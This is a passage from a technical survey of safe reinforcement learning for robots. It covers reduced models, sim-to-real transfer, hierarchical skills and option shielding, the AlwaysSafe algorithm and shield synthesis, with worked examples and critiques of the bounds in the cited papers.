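The assumption can hide large errors in the situations that matter most. Suppose the tracking error is zero on 90 per cent of steps and 10 degrees on the other 10 per cent, which all occur while the aircraft is braking in front of a wall. The average error is 1 degree, so the proof uses L times 1 degree as a limit on the mismatch in every outer state. For a braking aircraft, the mismatch could be ten times that limit.

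The theorem still holds, because the side-by-side argument used earlier for the one-step error gives the same bound without equation 14. While the two systems' outer states match, both receive the same commanded tilt. The reduced aircraft takes that tilt exactly, and the full one has whatever tilt it has reached. Given the history so far, the outer states therefore separate at the next step with probability at most L times the tracking error in that run. Averaged over all runs, this is at most Leₜ, with the large errors in front of the wall weighted by how often they occur. Summing over the steps again gives L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

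This version makes clear that the tracking errors and D must be averages over flights of the full system. During training, a designer sees only the commands that the policy gives in the reduced model, and the policy may give different commands when the real aircraft lags behind. In the quadrotor simulations of the earlier paper, the commands varied more when the controller's gain was low. A slow controller can therefore raise both α and D, and the designer cannot measure D from the training runs.

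### The quadrotor test

Rabiei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 1-kilogram quadrotor. It had to fly to the point (9, 9) without its horizontal position exceeding 9. The goal was on the edge of the safe region, so overshooting it horizontally was a violation. They trained the policy on the reduced model with PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that raises the penalty for unsafe steps while the safety cost is above its limit and lowers the penalty otherwise.

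For the transfer, they used a proportional-derivative controller, a standard design that responds to errors in the tilt and in its rate of change. The controller's natural frequency determines how quickly it corrects an error, and its damping ratio determines how strongly it suppresses the swinging that follows a correction. They varied the frequency from 2 to 12 radians per second and the damping ratio from 0.2 to 1. For each pair of settings, they flew the aircraft from 100 starting conditions with different positions and velocities.

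The aircraft left the safe region only when the frequency was at most 5 and the damping ratio at most 0.6. The average tracking error was also highest at these settings.

A test of 100 flights with no failures cannot confirm that a setting meets the limit of 2.5 per cent that the researchers chose for δ. If the true failure rate were 3 per cent, about 1 in 20 such tests would still have no failures.

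The training also departed from the theorem, which requires a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps in a run. It instead applied the 0.025 limit to a discounted average per step. In a run of 200 steps, that allows about five unsafe steps, so it does not by itself keep the probability of an accident below 2.5 per cent.

The flights took place in simulation, where the full and reduced models shared the same formulas for acceleration. This made one of the theorem's assumptions true by construction, though it would not hold in wind. The simulation as the paper describes it also has no random disturbances, so no finite L exists and the theorem gives no number to compare with the results. The experiment doesn't test the bound, but it does support the general claim that better tracking preserves more safety.

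### Physical robots

Experiments on real quadrotors provide some evidence about how to divide the work between policy and controller. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) compared policies that command velocities, policies that command total thrust and rotation rates, and policies that set each rotor's thrust directly. Policies that commanded thrust and rotation rates through a low-level controller transferred from simulation more robustly than those that set each rotor's thrust. One thrust-and-rotation policy flew a physical quadrotor at more than 45 kilometres per hour.

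Legged robots have far more variables to leave out. Cassie, a two-legged robot with ten motors, has 23 for its position and posture alone. Engineers often plan its steps with a linear inverted pendulum, a model that treats the robot as a single mass moving at a constant height above the foot it stands on. A fast controller then calculates the motor forces that make the whole body follow the plan. This makes walking easy to plan, but it limits the robot to motions the pendulum can make.

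In *Reinforcement Learning for Reduced-order Models of Legged Robots*, Chen, Bui and Posa (2023) used reinforcement learning to improve the reduced model itself. They began with the pendulum and let the learning algorithm adjust 90 numbers in its equations of motion. For each candidate model, a simulated Cassie used the model to plan its steps and walked with the full controller running. The algorithm favoured models that completed the task with less motor effort. They argued that a good reduced model doesn't need to match how the robot already moves, because the controller makes the robot behave like the model.

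The best model reduced a measure of motor effort by up to 21 per cent compared with the pendulum. On slopes, it let Cassie complete a 49 per cent larger range of tasks. For example, on a downhill slope of about 11 degrees, the longest possible stride rose from 20 to 37 centimetres. All these results come from simulation.

An earlier method, from *Beyond Inverted Pendulums* (Chen, Hu and Posa, 2023), optimised the reduced model without the real-time controller in the loop. On a physical Cassie, it lowered a measure of motor effort by about 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues explain that the controller may not be able to achieve all the performance that such a model predicts. In simulation, Cassie could perform a range of tasks up to 28 per cent larger with their newer models than with the earlier method. They suggest that this is partly because they could train with a more accurate simulation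 of Cassie.

### When a cruder simulator transfers better

If a good controller handles the details of movement, the simulator may not need to model them. Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Rethinking Sim2Real* on robots that navigate unfamiliar buildings with a depth camera. Once a second, their policies chose a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate. In the simple simulator, the robot jumped to wherever these speeds would take it. In the detailed simulators, a controller adjusted the robot's legs 240 times a second, and the software calculated the forces on them.

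They then ran the policies on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, in an office lobby full of furniture. They trained three policies for each type of simulation and ran each policy on the same five routes. They left on the manufacturer's collision avoidance, which activated 10 centimetres from an obstacle, so they counted how often the robot came within 20 centimetres of one.

| Training simulation | Runs that reached the goal | Commands per run | Close approaches per run |
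|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, Habitat simulator | 40% | 107.9 | 41.2 |
| Detailed, iGibson simulator | 67% | 76.8 | 12.9 |
| Simple, Habitat simulator | 100% | 26.4 | 3.1 |
| Simple, with Spot's measured movement errors | 100% | 22.7 | 2.8 |

Truong and colleagues give two explanations. The simple simulator was faster, so policies for one robot could train for 500 million steps in less than half the time the detailed simulators took for 50 million. The policies trained in the detailed simulators had also adapted to the quirks of their simulators' physics. One group succeeded in 49.8 per cent of attempts in its own simulator but only 22.3 per cent in the other detailed one. Spot's built-in controller was a further obstacle because the manufacturer does not publish it, so the detailed simulators had to use a different one.

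The real-world sample was small: 15 successes in 15 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18 per cent, and the runs shared five routes. The collision avoidance may also have prevented crashes in some runs. Truong and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that a policy can control through high-level commands on a robot with a reliable controller. They still recommend detailed simulation for learning to walk or to handle objects with fingers.

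Later work only partly supports this. In *NeuronsGym* (2023), researchers removed two models from a navigation simulator, one of how the robot responds to commands and one of the errors in its laser distance sensor. Policies trained without them sometimes did better in simulation but markedly worse on the real robot, and the sensor model mattered more. Deng and colleagues sent the humanoid robot NAO through a maze. It also followed velocity commands through a built-in walking controller, yet policies from the uncorrected simulator usually failed. In their simulated tests, a four-legged robot hit the walls because its policy, trained on a point that could change direction freely, took corners too tightly.

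*EIDA* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the disagreement. It keeps the simulator simple but fits the simulator's motion model to recordings of the real robot. The fitted model predicts how far the robot will move and turn in the next tenth of a second, given its recent commands and measured speed. A second model predicts the speed measurements that the policy will receive, which may differ from the robot's true speed. The reduced environment therefore includes the controller's delays and errors, and the policy learns to allow for them.

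On a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, policies trained this way reached the goal without a collision in all 20 trials. Policies trained with the simulator's standard motion model, which was also simple, did so in 4 of 20 trials and collided in the other 16. The policies trained with the fitted model also received a short history of measured speeds, so the motion model does not account for the whole difference. In a separate test on a simulated wheeled robot, Qian and colleagues changed only the motion model, replacing the fitted one with the standard one. Success fell from 92 to 76 per cent with a planned route to follow, and from 82 to 72 per cent without one.

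A policy trained in a simple simulator can therefore transfer well or badly, depending on how accurately the simulator represents the robot's response to commands. Spot moved at no more than 0.5 metres per second in the lobby, while the Go2 moved at up to 1 metre per second past closely spaced obstacles. Qian and colleagues note that a faster robot has less time to correct small errors, which may be why the standard model was adequate for Spot but not for the Go2. Fitting the Go2's model took about 44 minutes of recorded movement, some of it under the control of learned policies. This is a modest amount of data, but collecting it required running the robot in the real world.

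Very large robots may need both kinds of simulator. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue that realistic physics can stop a heavy humanoid from learning to walk. They estimate that doubling a robot's size in every dimension multiplies the controller gain it needs by 16 but the force its motors can supply by only 8. An untrained policy's random movements therefore keep driving the motors to their limits, and the robot learns little from those movements.

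Morgenstein and colleagues trained a policy for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, in a simplified model with no joint friction, delays or limits on motor force. Alongside the policy, they trained a network to predict the robot's next posture. A second policy then learned to reproduce those postures in a detailed simulator with realistic motors, and this policy ran on the physical robot. They report that the transfer worked without further training on the robot, but they give no success rates or counts of falls.

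## Hierarchies of skills and what they add to safety

A quadrotor can have a simple control hierarchy in which one level sets the tilt and a lower level drives the rotors. Hierarchical reinforcement learning extends this division to whole skills, such as opening a door. A high-level policy selects a skill, that skill's policy controls the robot until the skill ends, and the high-level policy then selects again.

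The standard definition of a skill comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who call it an option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states where the agent may start the option
- a policy, which chooses the actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends on reaching each state

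For example, an option might dock a robot with its battery charger. Its initiation set could contain only states in which the charger is in sight, and the option would end when the robot docked or lost sight of the charger. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so algorithms such as Q-learning can choose among options much as they choose among actions.

### Why a skill can ignore more than a whole task can

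A projection for a whole task has to keep every variable that matters at any point in the task, but each skill can have its own, smaller projection that keeps only the variables that matter to that skill. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, worked out when a skill can drop a variable without losing reward.

The running example is the taxi problem mentioned earlier, here on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked places and wants to go to one of the four. The passenger can also be in the taxi, which makes five possible passenger locations and 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The taxi has six actions: four moves, pick up and put down. Every action gives a reward of −1, an illegal pick-up or put-down gives −10, and a delivery gives 20.

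MAXQ splits the task into two subtasks, Get (fetch the passenger) and Put (deliver the passenger). Both use a further subtask, Navigate, which drives to a given marked place. MAXQ also splits the value of each choice. If the agent is carrying out task i in state s and chooses subtask j, then

Q(i, s, j) = V(j, s) + C(i, s, j),

where V(j, s) is the expected reward while j runs, and C(i, s, j) is the expected reward from the end of j to the end of i.

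Ordinary Q-learning stores a value for each of six actions in 500 states, or 3,000 values. If every subtask in MAXQ keeps the full state, the hierarchy needs 14,000. In a shorter paper, *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich gives five conditions that reduce this number:

1. Subtask irrelevance. A subtask can ignore variables that affect neither its rewards nor the changes in the variables it keeps. Navigate needs the taxi's position and the place it is driving to, but not the passenger's position or destination.
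2. Leaf irrelevance. The stored reward of a single action can ignore variables that do not affect it. Every move costs 1, so one number per move is enough.
3. Result distribution irrelevance. Some subtasks act as funnels, ending in the same state wherever they began. Get always ends at the passenger's starting place with the passenger on board, so the value of what follows does not depend on where the taxi was before.
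4. Termination. If the end of a subtask also ends its parent task, C is zero. Put has this property, because a delivery ends the whole task.
5. Shielding. The agent needs no values for states in which a subtask cannot run. Put cannot run without a passenger in the taxi. This use of the word has nothing to do with shields that block unsafe actions.

| Stored values | Full state | After abstraction | Conditions used |
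|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Navigate after each move | 8,000 | 400 | Subtask irrelevance |
| Completing Get and Put after each of their steps | 2,000 | 208 | Subtask and result distribution irrelevance |
| Completing the whole task after Get | 500 | 16 | Result distribution irrelevance |
| Completing the whole task after Put | 500 | 0 | Termination and shielding |
| Reward of the four moves | 2,000 | 4 | Leaf irrelevance |
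| Reward of pick up and put down | 1,000 | 4 | Leaf irrelevance |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 | |

Ordinary Q-learning cannot make these savings, because its single table must cover the whole task. In Dietterich's experiments on a taxi problem with random errors, MAXQ learned much faster than Q-learning when it used abstraction, but more slowly when it did not.

Result distribution irrelevance generally holds only without discounting. Get takes longer from a distant square, so discounting gives later rewards less weight when the taxi starts far away. The same would apply to a discounted safety cost. A designer using funnels in a safety model would do better to limit an undiscounted quantity, such as the probability of an accident in a run.

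### Reward after a skill ends

With these abstractions, MAXQ converges to a "recursively optimal" policy, in which each subtask has the best policy for its own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. But the best policy for a subtask may leave the agent in a bad state for the next one. If the taxi had a limited fuel tank, for example, the fastest route to a passenger might leave too little fuel for the delivery.

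Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed how to drop state variables and still find the best policy that the hierarchy allows. Their approach includes a third term in the value of a choice, for the reward after the current subtask ends. On two versions of the taxi problem, their agents learned better policies faster and could reuse skills from one problem in another.

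The drawback is that the third term covers the entire future, so it may depend on nearly every variable. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2006) reduced this dependence by having the agent predict the state in which a subtask will end, which the parent task then values. The agent has to consider only variables that matter to the parent task and that the subtask affects. For Navigate, these include fuel but not the price of the driver's shares, which no choice of route changes. In a test with two passengers, a recursively optimal agent was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places, far from the next job.

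In this literature, an abstraction is "safe" if ignoring the variables loses no reward, even if it causes harm. If hard braking injured a passenger but had no effect on reward, Navigate could ignore whether a passenger is on board and the abstraction would still count as safe. The resulting skill would brake equally hard with and without a passenger. To prevent this, a designer would have to apply the conditions to the safety cost as well as the reward. Navigate would then keep one more yes-or-no variable, and its table would grow from 400 values to 800.

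### Two safe skills can be unsafe in sequence

Suppose a delivery robot has one skill for driving along a corridor and another for turning into an office. Each skill has passed thousands of tests without a fall, but the robot started every turning test standing still. Now the robot switches from the corridor skill to the turning skill 40 centimetres before a staircase, while moving at 1 metre per second. It can slow down by at most 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 50 centimetres to stop and falls down the stairs.

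Conditions on where skills start and end can fix this. The designer could restrict the turn's initiation set to speeds of at most 0.5 metres per second, from which the robot stops within 13 centimetres. The designer could then test the turn throughout that range. The corridor skill would have to slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second before ending.

With such conditions, a guarantee for each skill gives a guarantee for the sequence. Let ε be the highest probability of an accident while any one skill runs, from any state in its initiation set. Let η be the highest probability that a skill ends outside the next skill's initiation set. A sequence of k skills then has an accident with probability at most

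kε + (k − 1)η.

For ten skills with ε = 0.001 and η = 0.002, the bound is 0.01 + 0.018 = 0.028. Most of it comes from the transitions between skills, which testing each skill separately would miss.

In Sutton and colleagues' definition of a sequence of two options, the agent skips the second if the first ends outside the second's initiation set. This stops the robot from starting an untested turn, but the robot is still rolling towards the stairs, so it also needs a skill that works from that state, such as an emergency stop, and enough room to use it. The check requires the robot to know its speed. If the projection drops speed, the robot cannot tell a slow arrival from a fast one.

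An agent can learn initiation sets from experience. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes skill chaining, in which the agent works backwards from the goal. It first learns an option that reaches the goal and a classifier that estimates which states the option succeeds from. Those states become the target of the next option, and the process repeats. The classifier learns from successful and failed attempts. For safety, an attempt that reached its target but hurt someone would have to count as a failure, and the agent would need to learn in an environment where its failures do no harm.

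### Choosing skills by their risk

A designer can build safety into each skill, into the choice among skills, or into both. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) builds it into the skills. Its definition of a skill includes start states, end states and a set of safety constraints that must hold while the skill runs.

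*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) builds safety into the choice of option. The method starts from logical rules that give the probability that a single action is safe in the current state. An agent that checks only its next action can still end up in danger, for example by accelerating towards a green light that turns red when it is too late to stop. The method therefore estimates the probability that an entire option will finish safely.

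For one run of the option, this is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, and the method averages that product over all the ways the run could go. The agent learns the average from experience, without a model of the environment. After each step, it moves its estimate towards

p(s, a) × [β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) P(s′)],

where p(s, a) is the safety probability of the action just taken, β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in the new state s′, and P(s′) is the current estimate of finishing safely from there. Ascari and colleagues prove that if no option lasts more than N steps, exact updates of this form reach the correct value after at most N rounds, whatever the starting estimate.

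The shield multiplies the probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an agent would choose equally between two options that finish safely with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After shielding, it chooses the safer one 90 per cent of the time, which raises the probability of a safe finish from 0.5 to 0.82. If both options had a 0.1 probability of finishing safely, the shield would change nothing, because it only takes account of how safe the available options are relative to each other.

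The tests took place in a simulated city grid, where the agent had four options, each taking it to the next intersection in one direction. In half of the runs it was school time, and pedestrians stood on the shortest route to the goal. A large map also had a military zone that was always forbidden. On a smaller map, each step had a 30 per cent chance of repeating the agent's previous move, so an attempt to stop just in front of the pedestrians could fail.

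On the large map, agents that had learned the safety estimates beforehand committed almost no violations. Agents that learned the estimates along with the task committed 87 per cent fewer violations than unshielded agents choosing among the same options, and 83 per cent fewer than agents trained with an adjustable penalty for violations. These are averages over ten training runs. The options and safety rules were supplied by hand, and the sensors made no errors.

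The estimate has a gap similar to the one in MAXQ, because it covers only the time until the option ends. An option that always ends safely gets a score of 1 even if every option available from its final state is dangerous. In the corridor example, the skill that delivers the robot to the stairs at full speed would score 1. Following Andre and Russell's third term, the estimate could include the probability of staying safe after the option ends. But that probability depends on the agent's later choices. Because the estimate of Ascari and colleagues doesn't depend on those choices, agents can learn it from runs recorded under any high-level policy.

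### A model and a guarantee for each room

*Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) addresses both the skills and the choice among them. An agent has to cross a building full of moving adversaries. The designer supplies a map of which rooms connect. Nobody knows the probabilities of what happens inside a room, but the agent can practise in a simulator of each one. Each skill is leaving a room by a particular exit without entering a bad state.

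A later version of the work, *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, sets out the method in full:

1. Learn a model and a policy for each room and exit. An encoder maps each state of the room to one of a limited number of latent states, and training alternates between improving this latent model and improving a policy that sees only latent states. The mapping must keep exits and bad states separate from all others.
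2. Measure the model's error. The transition loss L is the average total variation distance between the next latent state in the simulator and the one the model predicts.
3. Calculate each policy's chance of success. A computer can do this exactly in the latent model, which is small enough for standard methods.
4. Plan a route. The planner combines the map with these chances and picks an exit for each room.

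The planner has to track which door the agent came in by, because the policy for the right-hand exit may be safe from one door but lead straight into a bad state from another. The situation the agent meets on arrival, including where the adversaries are, also depends on the door. Each room therefore has a probability distribution over these situations for each door, and the method learns a latent version of it. These distributions correspond to the start and end conditions in the corridor example.

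The discounted value of success in a room is the probability of reaching the exit safely, multiplied by a factor γ for every step it takes. Delgrange and colleagues show that the value in the latent model differs from the value in the room by at most γL/(1 − γ) on average. They can estimate L from simulated runs without knowing the room's true probabilities. With about 15,000 recorded steps, the estimate plus 0.01 is an upper limit on L with 95 per cent confidence, however many states the room has.

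For the whole building, the difference in value from the start of a run is at most

(L_I + K L̄) / (p(1 − γ)).

Here L_I is the error in the modelled arrivals, L̄ is the average transition loss over the rooms and exits the planner uses, K is a constant, and 1/p is the average length of a run. The theorem requires training in each room to cover every state the agent might visit there under the planner. Otherwise, a policy could be accurate in the states it trained on but useless in the states where the agent enters from the previous room.

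A single deep Q-network struggled to learn the task in a nine-room building, even with extra rewards to guide it. The room-by-room method needed only four policies, one for each direction, and Delgrange and colleagues reused them in larger buildings without retraining. They used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Rooms | Adversaries | Agent's life points | Success rate | Predicted discounted value | Measured discounted value |
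|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 9 | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 25 | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 25 | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 49 | 47 | 7 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The skills transferred fairly well from 9 rooms to 25, but the controller almost always failed with 49. The predicted value was too high in every building, by a factor of about 2 in the best case and more than 700 in the worst. Some of this error may come from how long the runs took rather than how often they failed, because a discounted value depends on both.

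The guarantee does not rule out errors of this size. The measured transition losses ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. With γ = 0.99, even the lowest gives a bound of about 48 on the difference between two values that both lie between 0 and 1. The bound would be informative only with a loss of about 0.01 or less. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are quite conservative. L is also an average, so a low loss would not rule out a large error in a rare, dangerous state.

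### Learning skills in a crude simulator

The rooms experiment took place only in simulation. *SLAC* (Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín, 2025) tested a hierarchy on a physical robot, a Tiago with two arms on a moving base. SLAC learns the low-level skills in a crude simulator and the high-level policy on the robot in the real world, whereas the quadrotor's high-level policy came from the reduced model.

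Each simulated scene took less than 20 minutes to build from ready-made objects. It contained a whiteboard or a table, but no marks to wipe or rubbish to sweep, and it did not look realistic. A robot cannot learn to wipe a board in such a crude simulator, but it can learn which surfaces it can reach and where it will collide.

In the simulator, the robot had no task. It learned a set of 1,024 skills, which SLAC calls latent actions, each lasting five seconds. Every skill is a combination of settings, and training encouraged each setting to control one feature of the scene, such as the position of the base or the direction of the camera, with little effect on the others. The training reward also contained a safety term,

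−0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a′‖² − 0.2 × (1 if there is a collision) − 0.05 × (1 if the force is excessive),

where a is the robot's current command and a′ the previous one. It discourages large commands, sudden changes, collisions and excessive force, and it was the same for every scene.

The robot then spent 50 minutes learning each task in the real world, using its own camera to see. Since each skill lasts five seconds, it made only about 600 high-level decisions per task. Hu and colleagues compared SLAC with three other methods. SERL learns from scratch on the real robot, the zero-shot policy trains on the task in simulation, and RLPD continues training on the real robot with the help of simulation data. The table shows the number of successes in ten attempts after training, then the number of safety violations during real-world training.

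| Task | SLAC | SERL | Zero-shot | RLPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a mark off a whiteboard | 9; 1 violation | 0; 8 violations | 2 | 4; 34 violations |
| Wipe a mark while avoiding an obstacle | 8; 4 violations | 0; 22 violations | 2 | 2; 37 violations |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9; 0 violations | 0; 6 violations | 4 | 3; 26 violations |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7; 0 violations | 0; 9 violations | 0 | 0; 33 violations |

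SLAC succeeded in 33 of 40 attempts and committed 5 violations over more than three hours of real-world training. SERL, which started from nothing, committed 45. RLPD committed 130, nearly three times as many as SERL, even though it had practised the actual tasks in simulation. In these tests, at least, skills learned in a poor simulator were much safer to bring to the real robot than simulated practice of the task itself.

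Four of SLAC's five violations occurred in the task with the obstacle, a bin in front of the whiteboard. The simulated scene contained no bin, so the skills could not have learned to avoid one, and the high-level policy had to learn this in the real world. The safety term also only penalises collisions and does not limit how often a skill may cause them. Hu and colleagues measured how removing several parts of SLAC, one at a time, affected the speed of learning, but they did not test it without the safety term. It is therefore unclear how many violations the term prevented and how many the robot avoided because it had well-organised skills to choose from.

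## Using the reduced model to restrict what the agent may try

SLAC and the quadrotor methods carry skills or a whole policy from the reduced environment into the full one. A reduced model can instead just rule out trials that are too dangerous, while the agent learns its task by trial and error in the full environment. Such a model has to represent danger correctly, but it can leave out everything that affects only the reward.

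### Learning without exceeding the limit

Simão and colleagues designed the AlwaysSafe algorithm for an agent that has a reduced model of safety but does not know the rewards or transition probabilities of the full environment. The reduced model is cost-model-irrelevant, so every policy defined on its states has the same expected safety cost in the reduced model and the full environment.

The algorithm uses two policies. The abstract policy is based only on the reduced state. It is safe from the first run because the algorithm can calculate its cost from the reduced model alone. The full policy uses every variable and can earn more reward, but its cost depends on how often the agent reaches each full state, which the agent can only estimate roughly until it has collected enough data.

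The paper's six-state example is a fuller version of the earlier one, in which φ merges two states and only action a has a safety cost, which is 1. The agent arrives in state 1 with probability p and in state 2 otherwise. Action a earns a reward of 1 in state 1, and action b earns the same reward in state 2. Let p be 0.9 and the limit on expected cost be 0.1.

The best policy always takes b in state 2, where b earns the reward without risk, and uses the whole limit in state 1. There it takes a with probability 0.1/0.9, or about 0.111, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.20. The abstract policy does not distinguish between the states, so it takes a with probability 0.1 in both, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

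An agent that has to learn p can easily exceed the limit. Many algorithms explore optimistically, planning for the most favourable model that fits the data so far. Suppose the data are consistent with any p between 0.8 and 1. The most favourable value is 0.8, because the agent would then be in the state where reward carries a cost less often. An optimistic agent therefore takes a in state 1 with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Since p is actually 0.9, its expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which is above the limit of 0.1.

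Before using the full policy, AlwaysSafe calculates the policy's highest expected cost over all the models that fit the data. If that cost is above the limit, it falls back on the abstract policy. Here the highest expected cost is 0.125, at p = 1, which is above the limit, so the agent uses the abstract policy.

More data would not change this outcome. If the data place p within e of 0.9, the optimistic policy has a worst-case cost of 0.1 × (0.9 + e)/(0.9 − e). This is above 0.1 for every e greater than zero, so the agent would stay with the abstract policy forever. Simão and colleagues add a variant that plans with a stricter limit and tightens it until the resulting policy passes the test against the real limit. With e = 0.1, a planning limit of 0.08 is strict enough. The agent then takes action a in state 1 with probability 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, and its worst-case cost is exactly 0.1. Its reward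 is 0.19, and approaches 0.20 as e shrinks.

Simão and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy the agent runs during training exceeds the limit.

They ran three experiments, each repeated 100 times, and compared AlwaysSafe with OptCMDP, an optimistic algorithm that has no safety model.

In the first environment, the agent could stay where it was or move through three states. Each move had a cost of 1 and a reward that depended on the state, and the limit allowed an average of three moves in six steps. The cost depended only on the action, so the reduced model had a single state. OptCMDP exceeded the limit. Every version of AlwaysSafe stayed within it, but only the version that tightened its planning limit reached the best reward.

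The second experiment used the six-state example. An optimistic agent that had the safety model but skipped the test exceeded the limit. The version with the plain test never left the abstract policy, as the formula above predicts. Another version always planned with 90 per cent of the limit. It switched to the full policy after about 500 runs but fell short of the best reward, since it would earn only 0.19 even if it knew p exactly. The tightening version reached the best reward safely.

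In the third, the agent had to cross a grid of 4 by 6 squares beside a cliff, with a safety cost for walking close to the edge. Both coordinates affect this cost, so the projection could not drop either one. AlwaysSafe stayed within the limit throughout, while OptCMDP exceeded it for hundreds of runs. AlwaysSafe also lost less reward while learning, because keeping away from the edge helped with the task too. But the reduced model here contained all the transition probabilities of the full environment, so AlwaysSafe had only the rewards left to learn, while OptCMDP had to learn where each move led.

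### Computing a shield

Where even one violation is unacceptable, a constraint that holds only on average is too weak, and designers can use a shield to block dangerous actions at every step. They usually compute the shield before the agent starts to learn, using a reduced model with finitely many states. If the shield has to exclude danger completely, the model only needs to record which states can follow which, without their probabilities.

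Suppose a robot is driving towards a staircase. Its reduced state is its distance from the stairs, from 1 to 5 cells, and its speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and then it moves at the new speed. It falls if its distance reaches zero. The computation starts with all 20 states and removes every state in which every action leads to a fall or to a state already removed. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

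| Speed | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | removed in round 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 3 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 | removed in round 2 | safe | safe |

The first round removes three states in which the robot goes over the edge even if it brakes. The second removes distance 3 at speed 3, because braking there leads to distance 1 at speed 2, which the first round removed. The third removes nothing. From distance 4 at speed 3, for example, the robot can brake to distance 2 at speed 2, then to distance 1 at speed 1, and then stop.

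The remaining 16 states are a fixed point of the computation, meaning that another round leaves them unchanged. They form the largest set K for which

K = { safe states s : for some action a, every state that can follow s under a is in K }.

In each state of K, the shield allows every action that is certain to lead back into K. At distance 4 and speed 2, it blocks accelerating but allows the other two actions. At distance 2 and speed 2, it allows only braking. A robot that starts in K always has at least one allowed action and never falls, regardless of what task it is learning or how poorly it performs.

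If actions have random outcomes, this rule may block everything, so probabilistic shields instead block actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a grid world where the agent walks past lava on slippery ground. With either shield, the agent earned a high reward early in training and committed only a few violations. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward, but it slipped into the lava throughout training. In a second test, an adversary tried to catch the agent. The shield blocked actions based on the adversary's worst possible moves, so the agent could concentrate on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error.

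### Choosing coordinates that suit the danger

The fixed-point computation is only as useful as the reduced states it runs on. If the designer of the robot's shield left speed out of the reduced model, each state would have to allow for a robot moving at speed 3. The first round would remove distances 1 and 2, the second 3 and 4, and the third 5, leaving no safe state even though a slow robot is in no danger.

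The same thing happens when designers divide a continuous state space into a grid of cells, because the shield has to account for the worst state in each cell. In *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a point that circles an obstacle at a constant distance and so never touches it. They lay a square grid of 16 cells over the plane and mark the cells that overlap the obstacle as unsafe. The computation then marks any cell containing a point that moves into a marked cell at the next step, and after a few rounds it has marked the entire grid.

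A finer grid would help but can take far too long to compute. Brorholt and colleagues instead change the coordinates, describing the point by its angle and distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so a cell outside the obstacle leads only to other cells outside it, and the computation marks only the obstacle itself as unsafe. To find where a cell in the new coordinates leads, a program converts it to the original coordinates, applies the equations of motion and converts the result back. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way also protects the original system.

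They tried the method on three simulated systems.

| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite flying among obstacles | Angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Ball that must keep bouncing | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | Angle and a corrected turning rate | 900 | 400 | 0.5 s | 0.2 s |

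The ball's mechanical energy is a good coordinate because it stays constant in free fall. Height is a poor second coordinate because energy and height together do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. A shield built on those two marked every cell unsafe.

For the cart, Brorholt and colleagues knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They ran only three rounds of the computation on a coarse grid to get the rough shape of the safe region, then fitted a curve through its middle. The new coordinate is the difference between the pole's turning rate and that curve. This step needed no special knowledge of the system, but they have not yet made it into a general method.

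The savings are approximate because the grid sizes were chosen by eye to make the shields look similar. The transitions between cells were found by sampling points in each cell, which took 19 minutes for the ball in its original coordinates, compared with 41 hours for an analysis that covers every point. But sampling can miss a transition, and the proof assumes that the computation includes them all.

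### When the safety model may be wrong

AlwaysSafe and these shields can be criticized for requiring someone to supply the safety model in advance. Simão and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because people should understand a danger before they let an agent learn near it. They add that an agent without such knowledge would have to explore at random, which is not an option where mistakes are serious. They also believe their algorithms would still be useful with a partly known model, but they leave the effect of an approximate model to future work.

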